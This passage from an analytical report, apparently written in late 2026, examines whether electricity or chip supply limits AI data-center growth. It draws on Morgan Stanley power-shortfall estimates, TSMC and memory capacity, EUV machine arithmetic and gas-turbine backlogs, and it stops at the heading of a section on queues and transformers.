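The February figures come from Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), the March figures from Lichtenberg's *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (2026), the August figure from Lichtenberg's *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (2026), and the October figure from Bryant's column.

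| Date in 2026 | Shortfall through 2028 | Share of the power needed | Workarounds subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | about 49 GW | 66 percent (of 74 GW) | apparently not |
| March | 9 to 18 GW | 12 to 25 percent | yes |
| August | 38 GW | not given | no |
| October | not given | about a third | not stated |

Developers avoid waiting for an ordinary grid connection by converting Bitcoin mines, which already have large connections, and by installing gas turbines or fuel cells at their sites. Morgan Stanley also recommends putting data centers next to working nuclear plants. The net shortfall is the gross shortfall minus the power from these workarounds.

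Dividing the March shortfalls by the percentages of total need they represent gives a need of 72 to 75 GW, which matches the 74 GW from February. The difference between the two shortfall estimates must therefore be the workarounds. Morgan Stanley expected them to supply 31 to 40 GW (49 GW minus 9 to 18 GW), more than the 25 GW it expected by ordinary means.

The 74 GW must refer to new demand, because American data centers of all kinds already had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Patel's forecast for the United States in 2026 comes to about 25 GW of new site load. If Patel is right, developers will connect as much in one year as they could through 2028 without workarounds, according to Morgan Stanley's February figures. The gross shortfall is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity developers can build, though it better indicates how much of that capacity will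 need workarounds.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of the power shortfall starts from chip sales, so it depends heavily on them. If fabs deliver 12 to 25 percent fewer chips than the bank forecast in March, the whole net shortfall disappears. If they deliver 10 percent more, it grows by about 7 GW. A power shortfall through 2028 is therefore compatible with a shortage of silicon in March 2026. Morgan Stanley was estimating how much power the industry would lack if chip makers met the bank's forecast, while SemiAnalysis was saying that chip makers couldn't meet the demand.

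The racks alone for 38 GW of chips would cost over $1.2 trillion at Bernstein's price per gigawatt, so buyers would stop ordering long before that many piled up in warehouses. A real power shortfall would instead appear as lower chip sales, higher prices for sites with power, and more spending on workarounds.

The fall from 49 GW in February to 38 GW in August doesn't necessarily mean that the shortage eased. The bank may have counted from a different starting date or added new supply. The October figure could be gross or net. If it is gross and the shortfall was still 38 GW, chips would need about 114 GW, 50 percent more than in February. But the missing share would have fallen from 66 percent to about a third, so the outlook for power would have improved relative to the chips that Morgan Stanley expected. If the October figure is net, the shortfall had grown beyond the 25 percent that was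 the worst case in March, and the outlook had worsened.

Morgan Stanley has an interest in the subject because it helps finance data centers and power plants. On the page with the February estimate, one of its senior investment bankers says the industry won't get all this capacity built without borrowers with strong credit. A large shortfall makes lending to them look more necessary. The bank's March estimate is much less alarming, however.

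### Delayed and cancelled projects

If buildings were the limit in 2026, many data centers should have been late. Gardizy's *Why Data Centers Are Falling Behind Schedule; Jensen Huang's Power Summit* reports that executives and investors expected delays to be one of the year's defining themes. In April, Bloomberg reported that between a third and a half of the American data centers planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or canceled. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* repeats the claim and adds that companies were building only 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW planned.

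In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed this for SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They traced the figures to the research firm Sightline Climate and argued that the 5 GW was far too low, because satellite images showed that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for their own use. They also argued that most of the missing projects had never been likely to open in 2026. Developers had announced them without permits, financing, equipment or a grid connection, sometimes with opening dates less than a year away, although it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center.

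SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1 percent for the largest cloud companies' own buildings in North America and by less than 5 percent for buildings they rent. The company sells this forecast in competition with others, so it has a reason to call its rivals careless. But its objection about announcements is convincing, because the share of announced projects under construction reflects how freely developers issue press releases.

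A forecast can stay stable even when power is short. If a company can get only 2 GW of connections this year, it plans for 2 GW and opens on time, even if it would have built 4 GW. The forecast shows that the shortage of buildings did not suddenly get worse in early 2026, but not how much more companies would have built with better access to electricity.

The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues do accept had varied causes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December because of late deliveries and slow installation of cooling equipment. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific was supposed to deliver its share of 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025 but ran into permit problems, bad weather and a redesign to suit Nvidia's newer servers.

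Only their third large example is mainly about energy. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico depends on on-site power plants. The developers first applied to use gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines could stay under pollution limits. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same new gas pipeline. The pipeline company could not get permission to cross state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review. SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. In October, according to Bryant, it was still assuring them that the project was on track, although it had issued a legal notice that could protect it from the costs of delay.

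Bryant also reports that, according to the research firm Currence, half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not yet broken ground. This count has the same weakness as Sightline's, though a project without foundations by October would certainly not be finished that year. BloombergNEF reports that companies that have never built a data center are responsible for almost half of the American pipeline by capacity, which is a reason to expect more delays. One of them, SoftBank's SB Energy, has contracts for 8.8 GW, much of it for OpenAI, but only a fraction is under construction and none is operating.

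In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If chips did about 40 percent more computing per watt than a year before, the power needed to run them all grew about 1.9 times. That is in line with the earlier trend, so the delays hadn't slowed growth very visibly. If the estimate comes from chip sales, however, it includes chips that did not yet have a building to run in.

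### More chips than places to put them

In the autumn of 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". Bryant, who quotes them, notes that Elon Musk had already given a similar warning. Musk's company SpaceX would benefit if others believed him, because it rents out compute at very high prices, has been unusually quick to bring new capacity into use, and wants to put processors into orbit, where they wouldn't need a grid connection.

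The most striking figure cited as evidence that electricity overtook chips is the nearly $350 billion of assets that AI companies held but were not yet using, according to 卜, in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, which summarizes Bryant's argument for Chinese readers. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that is the cost of about 7 GW. But any industry that is building fast has many unfinished assets, and the total can include half-built halls as well as chips. The 14 large operators that Arnold tracks expected to spend close to $750 billion in 2026. If the $350 billion belongs to roughly the same companies, it is less than six months of their spending. Even the fastest data centers take eight months to build, so one would expect about that many unused assets even if nothing were delaying construction.

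Companies also avoid buying chips too early. Amazon's managers have said that it buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center opens. If buildings were running late across the industry, companies would probably postpone their orders, and Nvidia's sales would suffer. Instead its sales kept rising. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November, up 110 percent from a year before (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but revenue would be unlikely to double in a year if customers had nowhere to put the chips.

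Nvidia has warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its future results, as 卜 reports. Companies list many risks for legal reasons, so the warning alone is weak evidence, and Nvidia's spending is stronger evidence. According to The Information, Nvidia was paying $2 billion for about 20 percent of Lancium, a company that owns land and power connections, to help secure several gigawatts of pending power rights for its chip customers. It could add another $1 billion as more Lancium sites reach certain milestones, such as a grid connection. A chip maker would be unlikely to do this unless it expected power to limit its sales. The amount is small for Nvidia, at under 3 percent of one quarter's data-center revenue.

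In a much larger commitment, Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to support SB Energy's construction. In Kornai's terms, this loosens OpenAI's budget constraint rather than adding to the electricity supply. Without the guarantee, lenders might refuse to finance the buildings, and Nvidia would be unable to sell chips for them, just as if the power had never arrived.

Power clearly had a positive shadow price in the autumn, judging by what buyers paid to avoid waiting for it. Caterpillar and Bloom Energy, which make generating equipment for use at data centers, were accumulating orders from customers who could not or would not wait for a grid connection. Chips had a positive shadow price too, since Amazon was paying more for memory and Nvidia was selling twice as much as a year earlier.

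As of early December 2026, chips and electricity are both scarce, and there is no good evidence of a large stock of idle chips. The claim that there are already more chips than places to put them is best read as a forecast for 2027 and 2028. It will come true if fabs deliver the chips Morgan Stanley expects and developers add less than the 31 to 40 GW of workarounds the bank counted on in March.

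## How fast can the supply of chips grow?

Data centers will have more chips than they can power in 2027 and 2028 only if factories deliver that many chips. In the first years of the AI boom, AI companies got more chips partly by taking over factory capacity that had served phones and personal computers. Patel thinks there is little of that capacity left to take, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Further growth depends on new fabs and, toward the end of the decade, on EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML sells these machines.

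### Logic: the N3 shortage

TSMC began making chips with N3, its 3-nanometer process, in late 2022, at first mainly for phones and PCs. By 2026, Chiam and colleagues write, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD had all moved their newest AI processors to N3 at about the same time, along with many of the ordinary processors and network chips in the same racks.

SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's N3 output to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027. That would give AI about 43 percent more N3 wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. A gain that large can't be repeated, because going from 86 to 100 percent would add only another 16 percent. After 2027, more AI chips will require more fabs or a newer process.

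TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began at the end of 2022. Its yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. By March 2026 the company was short of cleanroom space, the part of a fab where the air is pure enough for making chips. TSMC can't install new machines until it finishes more of this space, and Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for two years.

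TSMC can still get more chips out of its existing buildings. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5-nanometer machines to N3 and closing two old fabs to free their space. These measures seem to have worked well. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 percent in the third, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period, so N3 revenue grew by roughly 70 percent. Higher prices may explain some of this, and the lines may not have been full in the first quarter, but output clearly kept growing even though capacity was described as "sold out."

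### How long a new fab takes

Patel's two to three years covers the construction of a fab. Its owner then has to install the machines, test them, and raise the yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work. TSMC, for example, had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and planned to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. In October it brought the start forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), so the work after construction will still take at least 14 months.

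Output from a new process grows slowly even after volume production begins. TSMC's newest process, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 with good yields, yet it brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. A company that also has to develop the process needs much longer. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop TSMC's next process, build capacity for it and raise output. Wei was also explaining why rivals couldn't catch up quickly, so this estimate may be too long.

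TSMC has announced four new N3 fabs:

| Fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in October 2026) | first half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

The dates for Taiwan and Arizona are close, but Arizona will start making N3 wafers almost five years after Taiwan did. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production engineers have to work closely with the research staff there. The first N2 fabs are also in Taiwan, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

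Fabs abroad also cost more to run. TSMC expects them to lower its company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. If the foreign fabs brought in a fifth of revenue, their own margin would have to be 15 points lower than that of the other fabs to reduce the company's by 3. In July 2026 TSMC nevertheless added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. Wei gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. The company is also building 13 logic and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with the five or six it plans elsewhere.

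### Memory

HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the version in Nvidia's Rubin processors. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026 but, at three times the area per bit, more than a fifth of the wafers.

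Each new generation of AI chips also needs more memory. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell, and the later Rubin Ultra should have about four times as much as Rubin. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has three times as much DRAM as its predecessor. A factory that doubled its HBM output could therefore supply far fewer than twice as many AI chips.

AI companies can't easily use ordinary DRAM instead. A processor exchanges data with memory through connections along its edges, where space is limited. One HBM4 stack takes up roughly 13 millimeters of edge and has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, so HBM is 20 to 40 times faster. With slower memory, most of the processor would be idle. Patel thinks Anthropic could offer a model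 at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, even with existing hardware, but that customers don't want to wait.

Memory prices are strong evidence of a real shortage. Memory makers were losing money in 2023, but in July 2026 Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7 percent. Market power can't explain such a large change, because the same few companies dominated the business in both years.

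High memory prices haven't yet led to many new factories. Patel says memory makers built almost no new fabs for three or four years because prices had been so low. After prices rose, they took another three to six months to start building. The fabs take two years to build, so they will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028. Micron, the third large producer, bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get space sooner.

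The shortage has also weakened memory makers' incentive to produce HBM. They switched wafers to it because it earned better margins than ordinary DRAM, but ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its margins have caught up. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect AI companies to have to pay more for additional HBM in 2027 contracts. This is consistent with Bernstein's assumption that the price of HBM will roughly triple by then.

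### Packaging

Packaging ran short early in the AI boom, but it was the easiest part of the chip supply chain to expand, because joining finished chips is much simpler than making them. TSMC has set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget for packaging, testing, photomasks and other smaller items, compared with 70 to 80 percent for advanced chip processes.

Packaging is also easier to outsource. A chip designer moving from TSMC to another fab must redesign the chip for a different process, but another company can package wafers that TSMC has already made. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor have taken on some of this work. When Nvidia expected licenses to export its H200 chips to China, it hired Amkor to package them. Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's rival technology, EMIB, for some of their AI chips. For these reasons, Chiam and colleagues described packaging in March 2026 as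 tight but easing.

Outsourcing shortens packaging shortages but doesn't prevent them. By July packaging was tight again, and Wei told analysts that TSMC's capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed Intel's alternative. A chief executive has little reason to invent a shortage that sends customers to a competitor, so the statement is fairly credible. The shortage may have arisen because TSMC planned its packaging around a limited supply of N3 wafers and then produced more wafers than expected.

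### Capacity from phones and PCs

When memory gets more expensive, makers of phones and PCs raise prices or sell fewer devices, which frees wafers for AI companies to buy. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Patel. That memory cost Apple about $50 at the old price of $3 to $4 a gigabyte, and it costs about $150 at $12 a gigabyte. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to customers. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins, and memory is a larger part of their costs. Patel reports that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting production of their cheaper models by half.

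Estimates of the effect vary widely, even within SemiAnalysis. In March 2026, Patel thought phone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. The same month, Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent. A 10 percent fall would free about 3 percent of the world's DRAM.

A 25 percent fall in phone sales would free about 7 percent of DRAM, which Chiam and colleagues compare to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. That comparison counts bits, but the same wafers would make only about a third as many bits of HBM, or roughly a quarter of the year's demand. Because cheap phones contain less memory than expensive ones, a fall in phone sales frees less DRAM than one would expect from the number of phones.

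TSMC can also shift N3 wafers from phone chips to AI processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and that a quarter of these could make about 700,000 Rubin processors. At Bernstein's figure of 220 kilowatts per 72-processor rack, those processors would need a little over 2 GW of critical IT capacity. All of the phone wafers would make enough chips to fill about 8 GW, less than half of the capacity Patel expected American data centers to add in 2026.

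So far, phone makers don't seem to have given up much capacity at TSMC. Phones fell from 26 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21 percent in the third, but total revenue grew so fast that phone revenue still rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. New phone models usually increase orders in the third quarter, and phone makers are moving to the more expensive N2. Even so, AI seems to have mostly taken new capacity, leaving phone makers with about what they had. That fits Patel's view that the cheapest phones, which don't use N3, are losing the most sales.

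### How many gigawatts could EUV machines support?

Patel expects the main limit to shift from cleanroom space to the number of EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. To print a layer, an EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Mirrors direct the light onto the wafer through a stencil. The light source comes from San Diego, one of the moving stages from Connecticut, and the mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

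Patel's calculation starts with the wafers for 1 GW of Rubin chips:

1. The chips need about 55,000 N3 wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
2. They also need about 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. These bring the total to about 2 million passes.
3. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it makes about 590,000 passes.
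4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

3.5 EUV machines, worth about $1.2 billion, can make the chips for 1 gigawatt of data centers each year. The data centers cost about $50 billion per gigawatt.

Memory takes up nearly 40 percent of the machines' time because it needs so many wafers, although each DRAM wafer needs fewer than five passes. Even if every 5-nanometer wafer needed 20 passes, those wafers would add only 120,000 passes, which leaves almost 800,000 for DRAM.

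The figure of 55,000 wafers is consistent with other estimates. At 220 kilowatts per rack, 1 GW of critical IT capacity holds about 327,000 Rubin processors. Chiam and colleagues' figures for phone wafers imply about 6.4 processors per wafer, so the processors would need about 51,000 wafers, leaving a few thousand for the other N3 chips in the racks. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so they could share mistakes.

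Patel's estimate for 2030 starts with the 250 to 300 machines already in use. ASML would add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising gradually to 100 in 2030. That makes about 700 machines, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by then, or 52 GW a year, which would be about a quarter of that output.

The 200 GW figure is a ceiling, and Patel gave some reasons why. It assigns all 700 machines to AI, although AI's share of even N3 was under 60 percent in 2026, and phones, PCs and cars will still need chips. The 700 also includes machines that ASML would deliver during 2030, which couldn't all be working for the whole year, so the 200 GW is better read as the pace at the end of 2030.

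Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Patel ignored improvements in the machines, although newer ones print faster and owners can upgrade old ones. ASML has also raised its plans. In July 2026, it announced capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30 percent more, or about 85, in 2027 (ASML, 2026). It said it was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. In March, Patel had expected ASML to make only a little over 100 by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. By October, the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

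If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 through 2030, there will be about 755 by the end of the decade. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions. In the last row, the average machine is assumed to print 100 wafers an hour, a third more than in Patel's calculation.

| Case | Machines | Share making AI chips | Machines per GW | AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's ceiling | 700 | 100% | 3.5 | 200 GW |
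| Half of the machines for AI | 700 | 50% | 3.5 | 100 GW |
| ASML's newer plans, half for AI | 755 | 50% | 3.5 | about 110 GW |
| The same, with faster machines | 755 | 50% | 2.6 | about 145 GW |

Most of the ASML machines that will be working in 2030 are already in use or on order, so the supply of AI chips that year depends much more on the share of machines used to make them than on ASML's plans to expand production.

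These numbers exclude ASML's newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel already uses them for some layers of a PC processor. TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030, so they will probably add little before then.

The maximum supply of chips is far above current production, but AI is growing fast. If the total power capacity of AI data centers doubled every year from about 60 GW at the end of 2026, the industry would need chips for 120 GW of new site load in 2028 and 240 GW in 2029. Under ASML's newer plans, and at Patel's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, all the EUV machines in the world could make chips for about 170 GW of site load in 2028 and 210 GW in 2029. AI would therefore need about 70 percent of the machines in 2028 and more than all of them in 2029. Even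 if the machines were a third faster, it would need about 85 percent of them in 2029. Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 is therefore plausible, provided demand keeps doubling.

Chip makers could also go back to older processes. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips at 7 nanometers with older lithography machines, as Chinese companies do. Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but that the chips would be much worse than one would expect from their raw speed. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than within one. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are made with the same generation of TSMC's technology, yet on some large models Blackwell is about 20 times faster when each user gets 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Some of Blackwell's improvements would work at 7 nanometers, but some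 of those in Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would not. Chips made on older processes also do less computing per watt, so using them to get around a shortage of EUV machines would make any shortage of electricity worse.

3D DRAM is a more promising way to save EUV passes. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically within a chip, which would fit far more bits into each pass. Patel thinks this is very likely, but not until the end of the decade or early in the next, and fabs would need a lot of new equipment.

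TSMC's investment doesn't suggest a doubling of supply each year either. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the investor news site Longport. In July 2026 it raised its budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that it kept that budget in October. Forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, so growth would slow to between 20 and 45 percent. Each new process also costs more per wafer, so a given increase in spending adds fewer wafers. For the total stock of AI compute to keep doubling, the yearly output of AI chips has to double too. At this rate of investment growth, much of the increase would have to come from better chips and from wafers that now go to other buyers.

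### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

Suppliers could have expanded capacity earlier, and AI companies would have bought the extra output. They held back partly because of past gluts. Memory makers lost money as recently as 2023, and a fab that opens at the wrong time keeps losing money because most of its cost is already spent. EUV machines that ASML shipped in 2020 will probably still be running in 2030. To justify buying a new machine, a chipmaker needs some confidence about demand ten years ahead, but its customers may only know what they want for the next two.

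Wei said in July that every customer gives TSMC an honest forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Several AI companies may each expect to win the same users, and together they would then order more chips than they could use. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and it checks the progress of its customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. A shortage of powered buildings could slow the supply of chips too, because TSMC would build fewer fabs if it saw that sites were late. The two shortages would then be harder to tell apart.

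Patel says TSMC prefers to give its scarce wafers to makers of ordinary processors, whose business is steadier than AI, but Wei said in April that the company doesn't "play favorites" among customers. Both could be partly true, since a company can treat customers fairly and still worry about depending on one industry. Customers who commit early also have an advantage. Nvidia made firm orders before Google did, and when Google asked for a lot more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5 or 10 percent more for 2026.

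Prices give TSMC and ASML less reason to expand than their customers' profits would suggest. Wei rejected a sudden four- or fivefold increase in wafer prices because customers couldn't survive it. According to Patel, ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their improvement. So most of the extra value of a scarce wafer goes to Nvidia, the cloud companies and the memory makers. TSMC would bear the cost of an empty fab, but it receives only a small part of what another fab would be worth to the AI industry. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* notes that TSMC has kept its investment at about 30 percent of revenue for three years. Its 2026 budget is about 35 percent of expected revenue, which is a higher share but not a very risky one.

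The same caution compounds down the supply chain. Nvidia orders a little less than AI companies want, TSMC builds a little less than Nvidia wants, and ASML and its suppliers plan for even less. Patel says that Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people working on the mirrors, and training more of them takes years. ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers, and a shortage at any one of them could delay its machines.

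By October 2026 some of this caution was fading. ASML's customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and the company acknowledged that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand. TSMC had about 20 to 25 construction projects under way and was in talks to run Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. But Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was building.

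Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure it would continue without a dip. Howell (2026) similarly warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the memory shortage caused by AI could end in too much capacity. Most fabs that companies start building now will open in 2028 or 2029. If data centers are late in those years, the new fabs will add to the surplus of chips.

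## How fast can the supply of electricity grow?

No company controls the supply of electricity the way ASML controls the supply of EUV machines. A developer who can't buy one kind of generator can usually buy another that costs more or uses more fuel. But a generator also needs fuel, transformers and a connection to the racks, and these can take longer to arrange than the generator.

### Large gas turbines

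Many American developers who want a lot of steady power choose gas. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Patel counts only three companies that make turbines for these plants: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan.

All three have years of orders. GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract at the end of September and expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). That total includes reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule before the customer makes a firm order. In July the company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that year was more than half booked (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers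 see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in 2026. Jaffe puts the wait there at about three years. Mitsubishi's backlog was 35 GW, up from 23 GW a year earlier, and it was scheduling its newest orders for 2028 to 2030, according to Utility Dive. Javier Cavada, Mitsubishi's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described industry-wide delivery times of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). So a company that orders a large turbine now can expect it between late 2029 and 2031. The plant around it can take as little as a year to build, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025).

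Gas turbine makers are expanding, but with some of the caution chipmakers have shown. GE Vernova plans to expand from 20 GW a year to 30 GW a year in 2030, but BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton thinks this depends on additional firm orders. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, although its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said it would not immediately seek twice as many orders.

Prices suggest a real shortage of turbines. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Patel says some buyers saw the shortage coming, bought turbine capacity between 2023 and 2025, and now charge a premium for it.

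Data centers compete with other buyers for gas turbines. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The company counts 70 to 80 GW of that as ordinary demand, much of it from countries replacing coal with gas, which leaves 30 to 50 GW for data centers. Since a gigawatt of critical IT capacity needs about 1.5 GW of generating capacity, the data centers' share could support 20 to 33 GW of new AI capacity a year. That would cover what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, but not the 100 GW or more of chips that EUV machines might allow in 2030.

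Data centers could get more than this by outbidding others. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said that so much turbine capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that many other buyers had postponed their decisions. Phone makers similarly gave up memory to AI companies.

### Smaller generators, solar and nuclear

Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks at least 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Some sell aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted aircraft engines, and others sell piston engines like those in trucks and ships. Nebius is powering a Microsoft data center in New Jersey with ship engines. In late 2025 SemiAnalysis put the wait at roughly one to three years for smaller turbines and 15 to 24 months for piston engines. Patel argues that makers of car and truck engines could add to the supply because their main business is shrinking and they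 have factory space to convert.

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, can arrive even faster. In July 2025 Bloom Energy, the largest American supplier, said it could power an entire data center for Oracle within 90 days. But Bloom planned to be able to make only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, so a customer who wants several gigawatts will wait much longer than 90 days.

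Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline. Baranko, Campbell, Hausfather and colleagues (2024), in *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, estimated that building a large off-grid solar site in the American Southwest, with batteries and backup gas generators, could take about two years, including the time to get land and permits.

The grid can rely on only a small share of solar capacity at the hour of highest demand. For this purpose, the grid operator PJM counts solar at 13 percent of its nameplate capacity, onshore wind at 34 percent, gas at 78 percent and nuclear at 95 percent, according to CSIS. At PJM's rate, the record 30 GW of solar that American developers installed in 2024 would count as about 4 GW. The country's total nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and about 2024, to 1,318 GW. But CSIS estimates that effective capacity stagnated or fell, because much of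 the new capacity was wind and solar and many coal plants closed.

When a coal plant closes, the utility must replace it before it can promise power to a data center, so delaying closures is one of the quickest ways to serve new customers. In 2023, forecasters expected 70 to 100 GW of the 188 GW coal fleet to retire by 2035, but utilities have since postponed many of these closures. The delays won't last, because about 70 percent of the fleet is at least 40 years old.

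Restarting a closed nuclear reactor takes around four years. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of Three Mile Island's Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, whose owner then planned to reopen it in 2028. CSIS names only two other candidates, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, because the owners of all other retired reactors have dismantled too much of them. The three together would supply about 2.2 GW, less than a tenth of the site load that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 alone.

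The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how long a new reactor can take. The utility Southern Company applied for the first permit for two more reactors there in 2006. Regulators licensed them in 2012, and builders poured the first concrete in 2013, aiming to finish in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, each after more than ten years of construction. Their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, or over $13,000 per kilowatt. Patel puts the cost of a combined-cycle gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt.

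Vogtle was delayed partly because the AP1000 reactor was new to American builders, who started before its detailed design was complete, and because its designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. CSIS thinks the next large American reactors will probably use the same design, so they should be faster to build. But even if construction took only six or seven years, a reactor that still needs a license would not run before the mid-2030s. CSIS doesn't expect smaller, factory-built reactors to contribute much before then either.

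### Queues, transformers and lines

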